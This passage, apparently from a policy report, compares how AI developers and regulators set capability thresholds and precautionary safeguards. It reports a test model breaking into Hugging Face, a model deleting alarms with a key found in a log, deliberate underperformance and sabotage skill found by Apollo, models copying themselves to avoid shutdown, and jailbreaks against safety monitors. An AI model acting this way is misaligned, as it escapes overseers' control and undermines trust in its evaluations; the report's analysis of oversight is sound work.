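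Opinions on the rewrite differ. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and later led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a qualified defense, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Both sides have a point, since the old rule was clear about when Anthropic had to act, and the new reports contain more information about what it did.

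### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic revised the AI research threshold twice after the rewrite, in April and July 2026. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a year's normal progress is equivalent to multiplying the resources behind a model by 9, a year at double speed would be equivalent to multiplying them by 81.

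The July revision also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which level progress would not suggest. The explanation is reasonable, but the company had again adjusted a standard shortly before it became important. The revision took effect on 8 July, and a model may have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

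In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, argued on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold had been crossed.

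Four days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because either expected or observed progress can meet the threshold. Anthropic's decision on AI research was in effect a forecast, much like Google's alert.

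The burden of proof had also partly shifted back. Under the 2024 rule, a plausible crossing in July would have been enough to require action. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to determine that progress has doubled or will double, though automation's role need only be plausible. Outsiders can't easily check either judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

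Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

### Two precautionary releases in 2026

Anthropic has also taken precautions that its thresholds did not require. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It instead gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the company based its decision directly on what it had seen the model do.

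The case for a temporary restriction did not depend on the leap in capability being as large as Anthropic believed. The restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong tool. If the fears were exaggerated, the public had lost access to one model for a while.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This is a milder response to doubt, because a researcher with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. It also suits cases where a capability is uncertain. If the danger comes from what the strongest model adds, a weaker model can answer without adding it, provided the weaker model is below the threshold.

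In biology, Anthropic treated Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace, for a well-funded team, one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could create a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic still added protections for both thresholds, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap*. It kept the same biological safeguards for the next version, Fable 5.1, and held its judgment about CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

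### If nothing can be ruled out

A trigger based on doubt may eventually apply to every new model, because tests that cleared weaker models stop working for stronger ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a model that had saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic relied on judgment when it concluded that catastrophic risk was low. If a dangerous model and a harmless one would both get the verdict "cannot rule out", nobody can use that verdict to distinguish them.

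A permanent trigger is less of a problem for CB-1 than it seems. If models can help novices, the trigger should stay on, and Anthropic now considers Mythos Preview likely to have crossed that threshold. A permanent trigger would be a mistake only if the models were harmless and the safeguards were a burden, and keeping narrow classifiers that already exist is a fairly small burden.

The objection is stronger at the next threshold, because a model that has passed CB-1 may or may not be close to CB-2, and the evidence that could settle the question is slow to collect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes how much Anthropic's conclusion depended on evaluations that people had to run. These evaluations are hard to repeat for every release because Anthropic now releases models every few months.

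Gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and recommends intermediate warning levels as a correction. Anthropic treated doubt about Opus 4 as a reason to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, but in the case of CB-2 it judged a model to be below the threshold while acknowledging doubt.

Cost may explain some of the difference. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, which it can do without settling the question. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding and would probably mean security at about the fourth level of RAND's scale, high enough to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. A company can afford to add filters when it is unsure about a model's capabilities, but if "cannot rule out" required that level of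 security, it would need a better way to tell which models justified the expense.

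## OpenAI's rule: treating a model as high-risk without proof

OpenAI also adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote that rule into its policy, while OpenAI has applied it case by case and explained it in the safety documents it publishes with its models, so it is less clear what OpenAI must do once it has decided to be cautious.

### High, Critical and who decides

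Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
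| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
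| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High model needs security controls during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so its rule was to halt development until it had.

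Every model in scope goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. It only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the company's board can reverse it.

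The options listed for the group do not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High. The closest is OpenAI's promise to "start to work on safeguards" if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. This promise does not require the safeguards to be running at release, so OpenAI went beyond it when it later switched them on for models it was unsure about.

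### From the 2023 version to the 2026 rewrite

The trial version of December 2023 had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that everyone had agreed medium-risk models could be released and that any decent model would be at least medium by then. The post defends the lower levels because they gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous models were becoming. Dropping medium also removed the last published step before high, so a model now goes straight from no label to a full set of duties.

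Version 2 also clearly improved how OpenAI judges its safeguards. OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. Refusals lower the score on such a test, but the score does not measure how hard they are to get round. Staff now write one report on what the model can do and another on how well each safeguard works. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, reclassified nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research, and added a clause on rivals' releases.

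In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it did so because, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

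OpenAI does not seem to have released the replacement yet. On 1 September, it was still assessing Astra against the existing thresholds, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Version 2 therefore appears to be in force, although OpenAI's practice has moved beyond it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and does not replace version 2.

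### ChatGPT agent, the first precautionary label

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High in biology, but treated it as High anyway.

The test results were mixed. For most of them, testers used a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

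| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments | Average person tested: 40% | Above this, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert: 42% | Highest of the models tested, but below the expert |
| Questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Strong expert (80th percentile): 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Between the two |
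| 10 hard questions that needed a search of the literature | OpenAI's o3: 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found the agent roughly as good as o3, except on tasks that required gathering material from many sources, where it was better in ways that would be particularly useful to an attacker. SecureBio may have underestimated the agent, because during testing it began to answer some questions after a single short step instead of a long search, and its scores fell. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but found errors that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

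None of this proves that the model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI acted because earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and because a series of small gains could take a model past that threshold without any one of them looking important. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, and a company adds safeguards only when a model beats its predecessor by 10. Five releases later, the models are 15 points better and the company has added no safeguards. A company that only compares each model with its predecessor can miss a danger that a fixed threshold would reveal.

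The most direct test of whether ChatGPT agent helps novices showed little benefit. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one using search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, average scores were higher for one biological agent (50.5 percent versus 44.7) and slightly lower for the other (36.9 percent versus 37.8). OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one. The contractors used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the result as a test of its safeguards, so a small gain could mean either that the model was not very helpful or that the safeguards were working.

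For those safeguards, OpenAI first trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on research that could be misused. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether each answer was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 84 percent of the dangerous material, and 65 percent of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI preferred blocking some harmless answers to missing harmful ones. It also offered rewards for jailbreaks, planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers, and banned accounts that sought weapons information.

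The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found seven universal attacks on early versions of the model, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI also guarded against the possibility that the model might help experts as well as novices, a danger outside its definition of High. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures.

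Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met every requirement for a High model. The framework calls for security controls at the High standard, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it met that standard. The post added that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. It also said it was unclear which capabilities would trigger safeguards against the model itself, an issue that became important seven months later.

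### The first High label in cybersecurity

OpenAI repeated the biology decision for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025, in almost the same words. It took longer to make the same decision in cybersecurity. In November, it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, very capable but still below High. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though each new model could be High. Its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High because it was not consistent enough.

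GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that all of them had required skill at finding advanced ways into a system, the ability to automate an attack from start to finish, and enough consistency to work at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each of these abilities and set a warning level on it, called a "canary threshold".

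A model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing them is not enough. The tests could therefore rule out a High rating but not prove that one was warranted, much like Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4. If a model passed all three, OpenAI could conclude only that it could not rule the capability out, as it did for the first time with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model did no better than its predecessor at capture-the-flag puzzles, and only slightly better at exploiting known kinds of web application flaws (90 percent versus 87 percent). The large gain was in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alarms. It failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake that exposed the key.

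There were also reasons to doubt that the model was high-risk. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security company. Three months earlier, Google had comparable results for Gemini 3 Pro and placed that model between the alert threshold and the CCL. The two companies define their levels differently, but OpenAI's canary thresholds served much the same purpose as Google's alert threshold and led to a stronger response.

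OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model and required identity checks for people who often did advanced security work. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the main monitor still found six complete universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided it could release the model anyway and fix the weaknesses later, partly because anyone who got past one layer would still face account monitoring and bans. The decision may have been reasonable, but it means users can infer from a High label only that a model has safeguards, not how well they work.

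OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the doubt when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without some of the safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous".

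The text of version 2 partly supports both sides. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, it lists security controls, safeguards against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. The misalignment entry has no further condition, which supports Midas. But the risk described beside it involves a skilled hacking model that also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI says the misalignment safeguards apply only to a model with both abilities. A separate table supports this reading, because it lists the requirement for a report on misalignment safeguards under long-range autonomy.

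The ambiguity was already apparent in April 2025, when the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the text as Midas later did, but added "probably". OpenAI had ten months to clarify the text and did so in a note in the system card for the first model affected. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the timing made it look like an excuse.

The bigger problem for OpenAI is that it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had no proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity but assumed that it might be, whereas it took a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy to mean that the model didn't have it. Yet OpenAI admitted in the same document that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on rough substitutes. If it had applied "cannot rule out" to both abilities, its own reading of the framework might well have required the disputed safeguards.

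OpenAI did have some reassuring evidence. It had monitored its internal use of such models for five months and saw little sign of misalignment. Apollo Research also found that the model rarely acted deceptively, though it sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests and was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it. But OpenAI's monitoring reviewed actions only after they had happened, and the company acknowledged that this would be inadequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. Under the framework, OpenAI could also have argued that the model lacked the autonomy to do severe harm, but it did not have the tests needed to support that argument.

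OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, and no regulator appears to have published a finding. The Hugging Face break-in that summer involved a different model, so it doesn't settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it showed that a model in internal use could cause harm outside the company, which the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent. Midas and another advocacy group, Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in the break-in seemed to have reached even the Critical level.

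### What a precautionary label should require

OpenAI's framework does not mention precautionary labels, so it does not specify which duties come with them. OpenAI never argued that a precautionary label carries fewer duties than a confirmed one.

One reason to require every safeguard for a provisional High rating is that a model with a dangerous capability is just as dangerous before anyone confirms it. Another is that the uncertainty may never be resolved. OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology in February 2026, more than six months after ChatGPT agent, and its cybersecurity tests cannot confirm a High rating. If a provisional rating came with lighter requirements, a company would have a strong incentive to keep it provisional. People outside the company would also assume that a model rated "High" had all the safeguards, especially when the chief executive doesn't mention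 that the rating is provisional.

The opposing argument is that developers choose their own labels. If a cautious label brings every duty and a possible lawsuit, a company can avoid both by setting its indicative thresholds higher or by concluding that its model falls just short. Midas could make its allegation because OpenAI had published the label. A less cautious company with the same test results might have called its model below High, leaving critics with much less basis for an allegation.

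This is a serious worry, but it is mainly a reason to limit how freely companies can avoid the label. If they published their thresholds before testing, they could not quietly move them afterwards. It is also a weak reason for dropping safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as monitoring a model that staff already use. Only the expensive duties could sensibly wait, and only if the company has listed them in advance and set a date for settling the doubt. In its note about autonomy, OpenAI named an exception only when it needed one.

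Halting development is the most burdensome duty, and OpenAI faced it in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On a strict reading of version 2 of its framework, a Critical label required OpenAI to halt all further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI instead paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue under monitoring. It had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level, but it had not done so.

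On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. The precaution was justified, and waiting for confirmation would have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days. The episode also somewhat supports the case for lighter provisional duties, since a company that had to stop everything might not have announced its doubts overnight.

### Reviews before each wider use

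The High and Critical levels depend on what a model can do, but OpenAI now also ties safeguards to how widely it deploys a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. Once staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. Before release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a review before each move to wider use.

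Internal use now has its own safeguards, so OpenAI doesn't need proof that a model has long-range autonomy before monitoring it. This changes the question behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

OpenAI also uses a simpler trigger for some of its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling whether a new model is as good as an existing one is much easier than telling whether it could help cause thousands of deaths. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also applies the "cannot rule out" rule to single events. If an alert suggests that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary,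 OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Capability levels still determine how strict the safeguards must be. OpenAI required its tightest security for Astra because Astra might be Critical, while a weaker model could pass the same kind of review with less protection. The reviews guarantee that someone looks at the evidence before each step, but their outcome depends on a sound estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in Constantin's report that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model.

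## Warning levels at other developers and in law

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models and decide for themselves what the results require. Other organizations use different warning levels, or none. Useful points of comparison are what evidence triggers a response, what that response must be, who decides, and what outsiders can see.

### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, offer the clearest alternative to Google's scheme. In their framework, a red line marks an intolerable outcome and a yellow line is an early warning of one. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can deploy a green model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development,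 deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Whether a model crosses a yellow line depends on more than its test scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes working back from an unacceptable outcome to concrete scenarios that could lead to it. Each scenario combines the deployment setting, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. Suppose a model is good at finding mistakes in virology experiments. With the same test scores, it might be green if only vetted hospitals can use it and yellow if anyone can download it.

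A threshold that also considers who would misuse a model is closer to how harm happens than one based on ability alone, but it is harder to apply. Two assessors could agree on every score and still put a model in different zones because they disagree about who would misuse it.

In July 2025, the laboratory tested 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Most were green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but several reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) were yellow. The report's summary does not name these reasoning models.

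In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had reached the yellow level, which is its early warning, and called for more detailed study of the threats. Anthropic and OpenAI use "cannot rule out" for the dangerous level itself.

Nobody had to act on these results. The laboratory had not developed the models and could not control their release. Thirteen of the 18 were open models that people could already download, so their developers could no longer control deployment either. The advantage is that the laboratory had no release date to protect, and it ran the same tests on competing companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare than those in the companies' own reports.

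### The February 2026 edition

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update with the same title as the earlier report, added newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It revised the tests in five areas but left out biology and chemistry, where the laboratory's doubt had been most serious.

The website summary of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* includes scores but does not place any model in a zone. In the persuasion tests, the models shifted opinions in the intended direction in 82 to 99 percent of cases. In the cyber tests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335 out of 1. The summary also states that no model got past production-grade defenses, yet its table gives three of them a score of 0.333 in the defended scenarios. This inconsistency matters because a model's ability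 to beat a working defense should affect its zone.

Liu and colleagues concluded that current risks were "manageable", the word the laboratory had used for the green zone in July. But readers cannot tell from a general verdict whether a particular model has moved closer to a red line, so it is less useful than a zone for each model.

The self-replication test shows why it can be hard to assign a model to a zone. The researchers told each model to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. To succeed, the model had to set up a separate copy that the process would not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70 percent of runs, but in only 40 percent when it used extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 did it in 50 percent, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, never did. In July 2025, the models in the yellow zone for self-replication had been reasoning models,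 so changing the scenario can change which models look worrying. Because the models had been told to keep the service running, one that copied itself may just have been following instructions.

More recent evidence suggests that the risks have grown. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the indices on the organization's risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a "key threshold". That threshold may not be the framework's yellow line.

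### An earlier warning for open models

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. Its safeguards for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it is deployed. All of these require the developer to keep control of the model, which it loses when it publishes the weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the zones to open models. Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, wrote the document together. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can access it and nobody can withdraw it. They also want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it, since safety training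 is easy to remove. According to studies they cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

A developer can fully release a green model right away, but only if the risk would also be acceptable after other people removed the model's safeguards. For a yellow model, the developer chooses a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or use through the developer's own servers while it considers publishing the weights. The developer holds back a red model until it has evaluated the model again. Tse and colleagues also propose that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, training methods, tools or the form of release.

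Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August, before the open-model framework came out. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the model to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The release shows that a company can follow such a plan, but it isn't evidence that the framework caused Z.AI to do so. Staging protects people only until the weights are out, so it is useful if defenders fix weaknesses in the meantime or testers find a reason to withhold the weights.

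The thresholds rest on a "holistic judgment" rather than a set of scores. They depend partly on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example through better cyber defenses or screening of DNA orders. This lets developers relax a threshold when defenses improve, but it also gives them wide discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend internal committees and detailed public documents, but do not propose giving any outside body the power to stop a release.

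### xAI's benchmarks

xAI, the developer of Grok, has used numerical limits, but most of them concern a model's behavior. In its 2025 framework, xAI set itself two conditions for deployment: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and lie in less than half of cases on a test called MASK. A model could meet the first condition and still be very capable of helping with a weapon, provided that it refused to. These limits therefore test the safeguards and do not warn that a dangerous ability is approaching.

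xAI measures ability separately, mainly with public benchmarks. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model scored 54 percent on a virology test, against a human baseline of 22 percent, and 79 percent on questions about laboratory protocols, the same as the human baseline. xAI cautioned that these baselines probably understate what experienced experts can do. It had nevertheless added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge in response to the results. This was a precaution, since xAI had not found that the model could help someone make a weapon.

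xAI did not state what score would require a filter, so readers cannot predict whether it will use one next time. It also wrote that Grok did worse than people on gene-cloning problems, but its own table shows Grok ahead, 67 percent to 60.

xAI assessed Grok's cyberattack risk by comparing it with other companies' models. The success rate on a set of hacking exercises rose from 43 percent for Grok 4 to 53 percent for Grok 4.20, but xAI concluded that the new model did not substantially increase the risk because it did not surpass the best existing models. Under this approach, an improvement triggers no warning as long as another company's model is at least as good.

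Public benchmarks have a clear advantage because outsiders can repeat the tests. But these benchmarks are a weaker basis for a trigger when their questions may be in the training data.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

All three companies published frameworks in early 2025, and only Microsoft's had a separate early trigger. Omitting one was not unusual. METR's list of the common elements of developers' policies that March included capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but had no separate entry for warning levels (METR, 2025).

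Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework begins with what the company calls a leading indicator assessment. Microsoft runs general benchmarks of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering on its most capable models, during training and again before deployment. A strong result leads to deeper testing for specific dangers, after which Microsoft rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Its executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. The company has to add safeguards only if the deeper tests show a high or critical risk. A false alarm from the benchmarks therefore leads only to more testing, but Microsoft gets little extra time to build safeguards if the alarm is real.

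Meta's 2025 framework had three risk levels. A moderate-risk model gave no significant uplift toward a catastrophe, and Meta could release it. A high-risk model gave significant uplift but not enough to carry out an attack, and Meta would keep it within a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Meta would stop development. Senior leaders made the decisions. The high level is more like Google's TCL than an alert threshold because a model at that level was already dangerous, even though it came before the worst outcome. Meta had no warning level for models approaching high. These levels describe Meta's position in 2025; it has since produced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and Tse and colleagues cite the second version.

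Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has no early trigger. It defines critical capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds any of them without appropriate safeguards. Amazon can prepare earlier but has not promised to.

| Developer | What prompts early action | What has to follow | Who decides | What outsiders see |
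|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tests, expert views or other signs that a CCL is near | A response plan; added safeguards are optional | Google; no named body | Whether a model reached an alert, but not the threshold |
| Anthropic | Doubt about a threshold, weighed case by case; a forecast for AI research | A case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports, partly redacted |
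| OpenAI | A likely crossing; in practice, also one it cannot rule out | Work on safeguards; in practice, most are running at release | Chief executive, advised by a safety group | System cards with many scores |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A yellow line, based on ability, attackers and setting | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Any developer that adopts the framework | Zones by area of risk in 2025; scores in 2026 |
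| xAI | Benchmark results, with no stated trigger score | Nothing fixed; filters in practice | Not named in the Grok 4.20 card | Benchmark scores |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Nothing below the high level | No release at the high level until the risk falls | Senior leaders | Levels described in words |
| Microsoft | Strong results on general benchmarks | Deeper testing | Executive officers or delegates | Process and levels described in words |
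| Amazon | No early trigger | Safeguards before deployment, once a model exceeds a threshold | Senior leaders | Thresholds described in words |

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

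Under that chapter, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for its models, normally based on their abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Then it must decide whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for improvements after testing, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that might fail.

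Suppose a tier begins at 80 points on some test and a company decides it needs a 15-point margin. A model that scores 66 is below the tier but inside the margin, so the company cannot call the risk acceptable just because the score is under 80. The margin works much like the safety buffer below a CCL, but it has to cover weak safeguards as well as growth in ability.

The Code also requires signatories to act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. This is the clearest duty in any of these rules to act before a threshold is crossed. But each company proposes its own tiers and sets its own margin, so a careless company could formally comply with a margin that is much too small.

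The EU's AI Office can check this because signatories have to give it their frameworks, though the public may see only a summary. The Code also sets standards for testing. METR's (2025) example framework, which is based largely on the Code, includes qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent outside assessors. A margin is more believable if competent people had enough time to look for what the first tests missed.

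Open models make it harder to determine who has these duties. Tse and colleagues note that a company that modifies someone else's model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The original developer may have tested for the modified version's dangers but be unable to monitor for them after release.

### What California's law adds

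California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they set and assess their thresholds, including for models they use only internally. The law permits several tiers of thresholds but does not require a warning tier, so it obliges a developer to act early only if the developer's framework promises that.

The law still makes precise early triggers more credible, but also riskier for a company to write down. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on that kind of uncertainty. Amazon would break no promise by doing nothing at an early warning, but if a company commits to particular safeguards at a published score, a prosecutor can check whether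 it applied them.

SB 53 also requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company could still raise an alert threshold, but it would have to explain why if the threshold is part of its framework. Google's thresholds are not in its published framework, so the company might be able to change one without having to publish or justify the change.

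New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. In China, the national standards committee TC260 issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks and on prohibited uses of open models. These recommendations do not legally require developers to act at a yellow line.

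### How the frameworks score

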